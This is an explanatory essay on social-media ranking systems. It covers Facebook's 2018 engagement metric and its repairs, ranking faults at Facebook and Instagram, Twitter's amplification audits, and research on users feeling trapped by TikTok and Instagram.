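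Students who keep using TikTok may not benefit from it, although economists usually assume that people benefit from a free product they keep using. A trapped student and a contented one may both open the app every day, so a company that judges its ranking by how many users return will count both as successes. Even an experiment that paid randomly chosen users to leave would measure only the $55.

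To check whether the questions themselves produced this result, Bursztyn and colleagues also put them to users of navigation apps such as Google Maps, who valued the apps even when asked about everyone quitting together. Among people who used a platform but preferred a world without it, the most common reason for continuing was the fear of missing out. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that 76% of these users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave this reason. About a third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction, which could keep someone using an app even if none of their friends did.

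### How far to trust the answers

The weakest part of the experiment is the question about deactivating everyone's accounts. The researchers told students that this would happen only if more than two-thirds of the students at their university signed up. On average, the recruiting company's panel included only 7% of undergraduates at these universities. The trial's registration (2025) calls the surveys "hypothetical-valuation" and mentions a lottery only for individual deactivation. Students in the Instagram survey nevertheless put the chance of reaching two-thirds at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more for everyone to quit. This suggests that disbelief did not create the effect, but the $24 figure still comes from a question about an event that was very unlikely to happen.

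When the researchers asked users whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. TikTok had looked worse than Instagram on the money question. The answers need not match, because the money question was about a four-week break on one campus, not an app disappearing permanently. But the reversal makes it hard to say which platform traps more people.

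The sample is also narrow. The 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users had an average age of 21, and 72% were women. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. People who depend heavily on an app may have refused, which would make the app look less valuable than it is. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% still preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that this selection severely limits what they can conclude about the average student, and older users may differ even more.

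Many students also struggled to state a price. In the 2023 draft, 18% twice disagreed with the valuation that their own answers implied. The researchers excluded them from the main results but report similar findings with them included.

The Instagram average of $6 is small for a method that sorted students into $20 bands, and fewer than half of the Instagram users would pay anything. The evidence that some users are trapped is stronger than the evidence that the average user is. The gap between the answers about quitting alone and quitting together is much larger, at $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram, and would remain even if the estimates contained considerable error.

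### What a better ranker can't change

These figures suggest that a company could make its feed much worse without losing many users. If a change to TikTok's ranking made four weeks on the app worth $50 less to the average student, that student would still be $5 worse off quitting alone. The number of people leaving would therefore give the company little sign of the harm.

Improving a feed can help users without making it easier for them to leave. If an improvement raised the value of four weeks on TikTok by $24, the average student would no longer want the app gone. But the payment needed to quit alone would rise from $55 to $79, unless the company also made it easier to stay off the app. Turning off a ranking algorithm may also leave some of its effects in place, since an experiment on X showed that people can keep following accounts they found through it.

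A company can still reduce the pressure on people who stay away. In their 2026 paper, Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without an account. If both were open to everyone, people would lose less by leaving. The researchers also suggest fewer notifications by default. A company has little incentive to make either change, because it can increase demand by making life without its product worse.

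Data portability, which lets people take their posts, photographs and contact lists to another service, would do little about this kind of trap. The researchers told students that they could return to their accounts at any time and find their content and network unchanged, so none of the $55 was compensation for lost data. Portability may help someone who stays on a platform because ten years of photographs are there, but exporting a contact list doesn't move the people on it to the new service.

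Interoperability goes further by letting people on one service follow and message people on another, as email does. The cookery teacher with 200,000 followers could move to a rival without asking them all to join her. People could also choose a service for its ranking without losing touch with their friends.

An experiment on TikTok's threatened ban in the United States gives some indirect evidence for this. In January 2025, researchers surveyed 900 TikTok users aged 18 to 27, according to a research brief from BFI (2025), an economics institute at the University of Chicago. They asked how much money each person would want to give up YouTube, Instagram or Snapchat if TikTok stayed available, if only that person had to leave TikTok, or if the ban removed everyone. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026) reports that people valued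 the other apps substantially more under a ban than when only they had to leave TikTok. A rival app that seems a poor substitute to someone leaving alone may therefore be a good one if that person's friends are there too. Interoperability might provide some of that benefit without a ban, although the experiment did not test it.

It would probably help Instagram users more than TikTok users, since fear of missing out was a much more common reason for staying on Instagram. It would not satisfy someone who wishes nobody used Instagram, because the same posts would arrive through another app.

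So far, interoperability has made more progress in messaging than in feeds. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to connect with rivals that ask, and in November 2025 Meta announced that WhatsApp users in Europe would be able to message users of two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket. The requirement does not cover social media feeds. In May 2025, US senators introduced the ACCESS Act, which would require online communication services to interoperate. Earlier versions had failed, and this one was still in committee when Bursztyn and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper. Platforms have reason to resist, and the researchers note that X has limited its connections with Instagram and LinkedIn, and that Meta did the same with the video app Vine.

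People can also leave together, at least for a while. By early 2026, 34 American states and the District of Columbia had restricted or banned phones in schools, which takes whole groups of friends offline at once. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest voluntary versions for college students, such as agreed hours without social media. Some of them founded Nomo, a company that encourages people to take such breaks together, so they have a financial interest in the idea. The researchers say it is an open question whether many people will take part.

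## Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions"

During 2017, people commented on, liked and reshared Facebook posts less and less, and they had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used leaked internal documents to show that the company feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. Its teams never established what caused the decline, but they suspected that professionally made content, especially video, contributed to it.

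In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He cited research showing that passively watching videos did less for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018), the head of the News Feed, described the aim as "less about consuming media in isolation". He wrote that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher. Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism, quoted his warning that this would leave less room for posts from publishers and businesses.

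Facebook publicly presented the change as a sacrifice, but staff also discussed it as a way to reverse the fall in engagement. The two motives were compatible at first. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

### One point for a like, thirty for a comment

Facebook needed a number to represent "meaningful". In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz uses the same leaked documents to describe how a team produced one in little more than a month. The team surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful, and learned that who was interacting mattered more than the kind of interaction. It also studied experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people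 would write. So the company chose the weights partly for their predicted effect on posting.

The resulting metric, known inside the company as MSI, had these values in the first half of 2018:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation (RSVP) | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five "tokens", which are roughly words. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were, which was 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers. Hagey and Horwitz report 30 points for an RSVP instead of 15, but the two accounts agree on likes, emojis, comments and reshares. Facebook used the points to measure the feed's success and ranked posts to raise the total.

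The points did not depend on whether a comment was friendly. A five-word insult from a stranger earned 9 points (30 × 0.3), as much as nine likes at full value. Metz quotes Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society, who observed that the note on the weights doesn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

The change worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to a 2019 research note cited by Metz, people spent more time looking at the News Feed. Both could be right if people spent less time on other parts of the platform. When Facebook surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many thought their feeds had got worse.

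### What publishers and parties changed

Publishers lost readers quickly. The data firm Comscore recorded a 13% fall in traffic for BuzzFeed, 12% for ABC News and 46% for Breitbart in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official, complaining that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. He cited a list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them arguing about race. If every comment was long enough to count and came from a stranger, the comments alone were worth 144,000 points. BuzzFeed's self-care articles and animal stories had trouble spreading, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

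Facebook's researchers found a pattern consistent with BuzzFeed's complaint, though BuzzFeed had an obvious interest in getting its traffic back. In November 2018, one of them reported that BuzzFeed links got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same held across 13 other popular publishers and domains. A publisher looking at its own figures would therefore have seen that stories with angrier comments got more clicks. The pattern does not prove that angry comments cause clicks, since a story about a scandal may attract both.

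Political parties described the same incentive. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that European parties had said positive and policy posts now got far less engagement. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain said they were trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning, and some European parties told Facebook that they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

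These are the parties' own accounts, and politicians have an incentive to blame an algorithm for an ugly campaign. Counts by outsiders are also hard to interpret. A risk-protection firm found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and society rose by 43% in 15 months, but its count began in autumn 2017, during the clashes over Catalan independence and before the ranking changed.

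Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes somewhat better evidence, from a study comparing local American party pages on Facebook and Twitter. By autumn 2018, engagement with Republican pages had risen markedly on Facebook but not on Twitter, so a general surge in Republican enthusiasm probably doesn't explain the rise. The researchers thought the ranking change might have doubled the shares of Republican posts relative to Democratic ones. One of them, Kevin Reuning, cautioned that nobody could identify the cause without access to the algorithm.

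### Why the old weights wouldn't bring back the old posts

Supply-side adaptation occurs when producers learn what a ranking system rewards and make more of it. The system then learns from their new posts. A hypothetical party page shows why this process may not reverse.

Suppose a policy post on this page gets 200 likes and 4 long comments, and an attack on a rival gets 100 likes and 20 long comments. With 1 point for a like and 5 for a comment, the policy post scores 220 and the attack 200. When the platform raises the comment weight to 30, the policy post scores 320 and the attack 700. The page's staff notice that attacks reach more people and write more of them. Over the next two years, some followers who liked the policy posts leave, and people who enjoy the attacks replace them. A policy post now gets 80 likes and 4 comments, while an attack gets 150 likes and 30 comments.

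If the platform then restores the old weights, the policy post scores 100 and the attack 300. Policy used to rank higher under these weights, but the order has reversed because the audience has changed. The model's predictions have also changed, because it has been learning from this audience for two years.

Removing the new weights would still relieve part of the pressure. A Spanish party that gave up attacks in 2019 while its rivals continued risked losing attention to them, much as a student who quits TikTok while friends stay on it loses touch with them. Lowering the comment weight would reduce that loss of attention for every party at once. A social media team that changed its style within a year to gain reach might also change it back for the same reason. Under this mechanism, recovery would be slow and incomplete, but the damage would not necessarily be permanent. Facebook later adjusted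 parts of the formula without returning the whole feed to its 2017 state, so those changes did not test how much of the damage would have remained after a full reversal.

### The repairs Facebook tried

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. His colleagues later focused on downstream MSI, a part of the formula that raised a post's rank if the system predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. A post could therefore appear in a user's feed because it was likely to start arguments among strangers.

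Early tests showed that reducing this term for civic and health posts curbed the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. In a memo that April, she told colleagues that he was open to testing the idea but did not think the company could "go broad". She wrote that Facebook would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

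Because the repair was limited to two subjects, it also depended on a classifier that could recognise them. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal post announcing a test, acknowledged that the civic classifier missed many posts in countries at risk of violence. The team planned to try three measures there that did not require judging a post's content. One removed the predicted-reshare term for all posts, another slowed down posts that were spreading quickly, and the third demoted posts that had passed through two or more reshares. Each measure would apply to 1% of users for a month, with another 1% as a comparison group. The team said all three had "proven effects" on misinformation. When a colleague asked whether the evidence on reshare depth applied outside the United States, a team member replied that demoting deep reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri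 Lanka and Ethiopia.

The angry emoji's weight started at 5 points, like that of the other reactions, later dropped to 1.5, and was due to reach zero around October 2020. Staff choosing between 0 and 0.5 asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public. Metz reports no test of what the cut to zero did to people's feeds. The cut could only have had a limited effect on anger, because a five-word comment was worth 30 points on the 2018 scale, 20 times the emoji's remaining 1.5. The same revision stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments, but comments in political arguments are typically neither.

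In August 2021, nearly a year and a half after Stepanov's meeting, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed ranking, said that for sensitive subjects the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

Reducing harmful content doesn't always reduce engagement. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021) describes a live test by Facebook researchers on a large video service. The researchers demoted videos with borderline nudity for people who had been seeing a lot of them, and overall engagement rose by 2%. But those videos were a narrow category shown to a small group. The 2018 formula was built to increase comments and reshares, including those on political posts, so demoting harmful political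 posts was less likely to bring a similar gain.

### Facebook's reply

Facebook's own researchers had said that the formula rewarded outrage and that publishers and parties were responding to it. Company spokesman Andy Stone addressed a broader claim when he told Hagey and Horwitz, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." Citing research, he correctly noted that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing since long before Facebook existed.

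Backstrom came closer to answering them when he said that people will exploit any system built to maximise something, and that Facebook employed a team to find and limit such problems. A spokeswoman told CNN that the 2018 formula was not a "sea change", since the feed had already used likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook had tested three strengths of the formula on some users before the launch. Those tests could hardly have revealed what the Polish party did, because a party gains little by rewriting its campaign for a small share of users. Content producers start adapting in earnest only once a change reaches everyone.

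### Less politics, then more

Facebook also began to show people less news and political content. It announced tests in February 2021, expanded them that August, and had applied the policy worldwide by July 2022. In April 2023 it added further limits, including a rule against showing several political posts in a row. On 7 January 2025 the company, by then renamed Meta, announced that it was ending the policy.

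Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, measured the effects from outside the company. They collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025, along with the likes and other reactions to them. For comparison, they collected posts from 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League.

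Reactions per news post fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the other pages rose. News organisations did not post less, and visits to some of their websites stayed fairly stable. Talaga's team used an algorithm to find the dates when the pattern of reactions shifted. The two statistically significant drops during the policy came around April 2022, from 1,793 reactions per post to 1,185, and around June 2023, from 845 to 520.

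The 78% figure depends on the starting point. It matches the fall to 520 from an average of 2,397 between April 2020 and March 2021, a period that included a presidential election. The fall is about two-thirds when measured from the calmer period before that, which averaged 1,551.

The estimated date of the 2022 drop is six weeks before the expansion that Talaga and colleagues match it to, and even the end of its margin of error is two days before the expansion. A technical fault in Facebook's ranking in 2021–22 overlaps with this period. The 2023 drop happened around the time of Meta's block on news in Canada, so some of it may be due to Canadian readers who could no longer see the posts. Pages about football and shopping are also an imperfect comparison, because interest in politics, unlike interest in football, tends to fall after an election. But these problems would have to be large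 to explain a fall of this size, and the direct comparison with other pages makes ranking the most likely main cause.

After the last shift, which the researchers date to around December 2024, reactions per post rose from 633 to 1,193. They rose only for outlets that independent raters had scored as low or medium in quality. During the restrictions, reactions had fallen to similar levels in all three quality groups. Talaga and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the new ranking favours less reliable outlets or whether the start of Donald Trump's second term drove the increase. Their data end five weeks after Meta's announcement, and they counted reactions and posts but did not measure the posts' tone. The study therefore shows how strongly a platform can raise or lower the attention publishers receive, but not whether publishers returned to what they wrote before 2018.

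### An audit of Twitter

Outsiders could not rerun Facebook's 2018 feed with different weights, but on Twitter they could at least compare the engagement ranking with a chronological feed for the same person. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers obtained the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, with the two feeds mixed together in random order.

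The researchers report differences in standard deviations, based on how widely ratings varied in the chronological feed. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and one of 0.8 is large. Tweets from the engagement feed were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (both by 0.24). Among political tweets, those from the engagement feed expressed much more anger (0.75) and left readers feeling somewhat worse about the other side (0.17).

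Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown. They slightly preferred the engagement feed overall (0.06), but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (0.18). Twitter's internal tests had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the service, so for political tweets, time spent and stated preferences favored different feeds.

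The researchers built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, hostility fell sharply and people did not see more tweets from their own side. The tie-breaking rule had a large effect because people could answer only yes, no or indifferent, which made ties frequent.

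The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and rating twenty tweets in a row is unlike scrolling. The audit also captured only a single moment, which is a more important limit for Facebook's case. If years of engagement ranking had already led people to write angrier tweets, those tweets would appear in the chronological feed too. The ranking also influences whom people follow, which determines what the chronological feed contains. Subtracting one feed from the other removes both effects, so the audit may understate the ranking's long-term effect. The experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election could not detect changes in what people produce either.

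### How much leaked documents can prove

Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's decisions comes from Frances Haugen, a former member of its civic integrity team, who gave more than 1,300 internal documents to Congress and journalists. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues published part of the collection in batches in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, after a committee of outside experts reviewed and redacted it. They left out two of a series of notes explaining the MSI metric because the two contained sensitive information, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*.

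Zuckerberg objected to what he called "a coordinated effort to selectively use leaked documents", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Does Facebook reward outrage*. Someone who worked on harmful content would have had access to many documents about it, and readers cannot tell from such a collection how many proposed fixes Facebook adopted without argument. Meta could settle some of the disputes by publishing its test results.

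The documents are strongest as evidence of what employees knew and when. Nobody in 2018 had a reason to invent a memo that embarrassed their employer, and the dates make it hard to claim later that the problem was a surprise. The documents are weaker evidence of how large the effects were, because a phrase such as "proven effects" is of little use without the underlying numbers. They are also weaker evidence of motive, because Stepanov's account of what Zuckerberg wanted is one person's summary of a meeting. The company's actions over the following year are consistent with that account, however.

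### A metric with a veto over its own repair

Facebook detected this harm within a year of the launch, which is fast compared with the decades it took to recognise the effects of cars. Its staff also traced part of the harm to a specific term in the formula, and supported this finding with tests on civic and health posts that outsiders could not have run.

Facebook could also fix the formula quickly when it wanted to. In April 2018, three months after the announcement, it found that the new ranking was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it would balance MSI with more video. Facebook received the complaint about outrage that autumn and first reduced downstream MSI about a year and a half later, for two subjects.

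The condition in Stepanov's memo explains much of the difference. Facebook could roll out a repair broadly only if it did not materially reduce MSI. Angry comments and reshares counted towards MSI, so the more of them a repair removed, the more likely it was to fail that condition.

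## Facebook's ranking fault of 2021–22

With the 2018 formula, Facebook's staff found the cause of a harm, but the company limited the repair. In October 2021, its engineers saw misinformation surging through the News Feed and wanted to stop it, but couldn't find the cause.

Facebook pays outside fact-checkers to review posts, and its ranking normally demotes posts from accounts that repeatedly share misinformation. In 2021–22 that demotion failed, and views of harmful content surged. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then recurred repeatedly until engineers fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The public learned of it 20 days later, when the technology site The Verge published details of an internal report that called it a "massive ranking failure". The AI Incident Database lists the article as *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022).

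Meta confirmed the incident but disputed its size. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, responded to The Verge and the news agency AFP. The Jakarta Post ran AFP's story as *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022).

| | Internal report, as The Verge described it | Meta's spokesman |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Views of repeat offenders' posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide; up to half of all News Feed views faced potential "integrity risks" | "Small, temporary increases to internal metrics"; the bug affected "only a very small number of views" |
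| Duration | October 2021 to 11 March 2022, on and off | "Five separate occasions" |
| Cause | A technical flaw dating from 2019, with no noticeable effect until October 2021 | A software bug |
| Other content | Demotion also failed for probable nudity, violence and Russian state media | Removals, fact-checking labels and other demotions kept working |

The Verge's article gives the duration as six months, but October to 11 March is a little over five at most.

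The two accounts of the fault's size can both be true. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 views normally go to repeat offenders' posts. A 30% rise makes that 130, which is a large increase in misinformation but adds only 0.3% to total views. On a feed with a billion views a day, that would still be three million extra views daily. Osborne argued that most posts are never eligible for demotion, which fits this arithmetic, but he gave no figures. The "half of all views" figure may count every view that passed through the faulty part of the system, whether or not it included a post due for demotion.

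Some coverage, including *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022), described the fault as promoting the posts. A failed demotion is enough to explain the rise, because each post returns to the rank set by its predicted engagement, which may be high. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts the closer they come to breaking the rules.

### Why the engineers couldn't find the cause

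An engineer looking for a fault usually starts with the latest changes. In October 2021, that search would have missed a flaw that was at least 21 months old. Something must have activated it that month, but Osborne did not say what. Because the surges came and went, an engineer who changed a setting and saw one subside could not tell whether the change had worked until the next surge.

Dormant faults are a known hazard of large software systems. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers, cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code that nobody had removed. "Technical debt" is the programmer Ward Cunningham's metaphor for the extra work that building software quickly creates later. Sculley and colleagues argue that systems that learn from data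 build up additional debt that engineers can't find by reading the code.

Entanglement is one reason a fix to a ranking model can have unintended effects. A model combines many inputs, so a change to one changes how much it relies on the others. Suppose a feed predicts comments from a post's length and from how many comments its author usually gets, and a logging error counts some of those comments twice. After an engineer corrects the error and the model is retrained, it gives more weight to the comment count and less to the length, so short posts by popular authors rise in everyone's feed. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

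An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the team that runs the model. Suppose a classifier scores posts from 0 to 1 for misinformation, and the feed demotes anything above 0.8. The team that chooses push notifications finds the scores in a log and starts blocking posts above 0.8, without telling anyone. Later, the classifier's owners recalibrate it, and posts that used to score 0.85 now score 0.75. They warn the feed team, which lowers its threshold to 0.7. The notifications team doesn't know about the change and keeps its threshold at 0.8, so misleading posts start going out as notifications.

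This can set off a hidden feedback loop, in which two systems influence each other through their users. People open the notifications and comment on the posts, so the feed's model starts to predict more comments on similar posts. Misinformation then rises in the feed even though nobody has changed the feed's code. Sculley and colleagues give the example of one system that chooses the products on a web page and another that chooses the reviews beside them. They add that such loops are harder to detect when they develop gradually, as they may if the models are updated infrequently.

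Sculley and colleagues recommend restricting access to a model's output, which prevents undeclared consumers. Whether any of these mechanisms delayed Facebook is unknown, because "a software bug" could describe almost any fault.

### Twitter's holdout group

A holdout group is a random sample of users who don't get a new feature, so the company can measure the feature's effect on everyone else. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept 1% of its users worldwide on the chronological feed. Four years later, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group with a random 4% of users with the ranked feed. The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds* puts the groups at about 11.6 million and 46.5 million accounts. Many were dormant, but nearly two million people in the holdout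 used Twitter daily.

The researchers measured how much further a set of tweets travelled in the ranked feed:

amplification = (share of ranked group reached ÷ share of holdout reached) − 1

If a party's tweets reach 3% of the holdout and 6% of the ranked group, the amplification is 100%. A tweet counted as reaching someone if at least half of it stayed on their screen for half a second.

Huszár and colleagues applied this to 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries, from April to August 2020. In six countries, the ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. There was no significant difference in Germany. The ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than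 moderate ones.

When the researchers compared individual politicians, however, they found no link between party and amplification. Both results can hold because politicians' audiences overlap. For example, two parties might each have two politicians who reach the same 100 people in the chronological feed. In the ranked feed each politician reaches those 100 and 50 more, an amplification of 50%. If the first party's politicians each gain a different 50 people, the party's combined audience grows from 100 to 200, an amplification of 100%. If the second party's politicians both gain the same 50, its combined audience grows only to 150, an amplification of 50%.

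For American news, the result depended on who rated the outlets' politics. Under one set of ratings, partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones, and the right gained slightly more than the left. Under the other, the clearest difference was that the partisan left was amplified little, at 10.5%.

The ranking still affected the holdout group, whose members saw tweets that people with ranked feeds had shared and got algorithmic suggestions of whom to follow. Huszár and colleagues therefore think their figures probably understate the effect.

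Twitter published the findings itself in October 2021 and admitted that it had established what was happening but not why. It wrote that the cause was "a significantly more difficult question to answer" because the pattern arose from the interaction between people and the platform. Facebook's engineers were looking for a single defect, which they eventually found, whereas Twitter had no obvious defect to look for.

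*Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021), from the research centre CSMaP at New York University, offered one possible explanation, that conservative politicians attract more critical replies. A model that predicts replies would count these as interest even when they were mockery.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) tested several explanations on the Twitter feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts again gained more from the ranking, among both Democratic and Republican users. The advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Elon Musk, by then Twitter's owner, replied to it or retweeted it. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 participants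 and in the ranked feeds of 179.

Musk did not yet own Twitter in 2020, so his attention can't explain that year's result, but posting style might. These correlations come from one fortnight, so they don't settle the question. Even if posting style were the explanation, the ranking would still be at fault, because Twitter chose to build a system that rewards agitating posts.

### Instagram's error of February 2025

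Users noticed Instagram's fault before the company mentioned it. On 25 and 26 February 2025, people around the world found Reels, the app's short-video feed, full of killings and accidents. 404 Media's *Instagram 'Error' Turned Reels Into Neverending Scroll of Murder, Gore, and Violence* describes a reader whose feed was "typically dogs and bikes". A journalist logged into the reader's account, scrolled for about 15 minutes and found that most of the videos were behind "sensitive content" warnings. PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025) reports that the videos also reached people who had chosen the strictest setting for such content.

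Meta apologised on the Wednesday night and said it had fixed the error, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gruber (2025) quotes. The announcement came about a day after the first complaints, compared with five months for the Facebook fault. The repair may have taken longer to reach everyone. Straight Arrow News' *Meta apologizes after Instagram users subjected to graphic content* notes that a Journal reporter still saw violent videos after the announcement.

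Meta did not explain the cause publicly at the time, and it declined to say how many people the error had affected. The month before, it had announced that its automated systems would focus on removing only the most serious violations. *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels* (Duffy, 2025) reported that a spokesperson told CNN the error was unrelated to this. Outsiders cannot check the denial because Meta did not disclose the cause.

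Some effects outlasted the fix. CBS News interviewed Matthew Furman, a student who ran more than 40 pages of violent videos. He saw months-old posts go viral on 26 February and estimated that he gained 200,000 followers that day. Fixing the feed would not remove those followers, who are also worth money. Page owners told CBS News that an account with about 100,000 followers sells for $1,000 to $3,000, and that the buyer can delete the posts and keep the audience. The investigation also found Instagram recommending more than 300 accounts whose posts it had previously flagged as sensitive, so the normal state that Meta restored had a milder version of the same problem.

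### Tools that shorten the delay

One way to catch a fault sooner is a staged release. Engineers give a change to perhaps 1% of users, compare them with everyone else, and extend it to 5%, 25% and finally all users if nothing goes wrong. If something does, they can roll back to the previous version, which can stop a harm before anyone understands it. A rollback might explain how Meta fixed Instagram so quickly, though the company hasn't said so.

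A staged release in 2019 would not have caught Facebook's fault, because the flaw had no noticeable effect for about two years. Rolling back to September 2021 would have restored a version that already contained it. A rollback also requires engineers to restore the old model and exclude data logged during the fault from its retraining.

To monitor a running system, Sculley and colleagues suggest comparing its predictions with what users actually do, and raising an alarm if it takes an action more often than a set limit. For demotion, a lower limit would be more useful. If a feed normally demotes a million posts an hour and the number falls to 600,000, engineers should investigate. A company can also track prevalence, the share of views that go to harmful posts, which it estimates by having reviewers check a random sample.

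Small rises in harmful content are hard to detect by sampling. If one view in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers check 10,000 views a week, they will find about ten. A 30% rise adds three, and the count often moves by three through chance alone. Checking 100,000 views would reveal the rise, because the count would go from about 100 to 130, and chance typically moves it by only ten. A 3% rise would still be too small to detect. Users don't notice such changes either. They will complain if their feed turns from dogs to murders, but not if they see 13 misleading posts a month instead of ten.

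An alarm can miss a slow rise even when prevalence is measured perfectly. Suppose it sounds when prevalence is more than 10% higher than the week before. A sudden jump of 30% would set it off, but a rise of 1% a week never would, even though prevalence would be up by 31% after 27 weeks. Comparing each week with a fixed date would catch the slow rise, but an election or a war would also set off the alarm. Sculley and colleagues advise making limits broad enough to avoid false alarms, which lets larger slow changes go undetected.

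A long-running holdout is the best way to detect slow changes, because its members receive none of them. If a company releases 20 changes that each raise harmful views by 1%, each may pass a test that can't detect rises below 2%, but comparison with the holdout will show a combined rise of 22%. A holdout can still miss a fault that affects both groups. Twitter, for example, applied its rules for hiding misleading tweets to both the holdout and the ranked feed.

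A holdout also cannot identify which of the 20 changes did the damage. Twitter's holdout compared the chronological feed with the combined result of four years of ranking changes, some of which the company had made in response to the holdout's results. To separate the changes, a company would need a holdout for each one or would have to switch them off one at a time. Even that might not work, because entanglement means that removing one change alters the effects of the other 19.

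## YouTube's 2019 reduction of borderline recommendations

YouTube was more willing to act than Facebook, which limited the repair of its 2018 formula because a broader repair might have reduced comments and shares. In January 2019 YouTube began to recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, and in December it reported that the time Americans spent watching these videos from recommendations had fallen by 70%. The change is the strongest candidate for a successful correction of a large recommender, because outsiders' measurements support part of YouTube's claim.

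### Clicks, watch time and stars

YouTube had already changed its objective once, when it switched from clicks to watch time in 2012, first for suggested videos in March and later for search. Views immediately fell by 20%, as YouTube recalled in 2021, while time spent watching rose. Within months, some creators were shortening their videos so that more viewers would finish them, and others were making them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that neither tactic was reliable, because the system rewarded what a video added to the whole viewing session.

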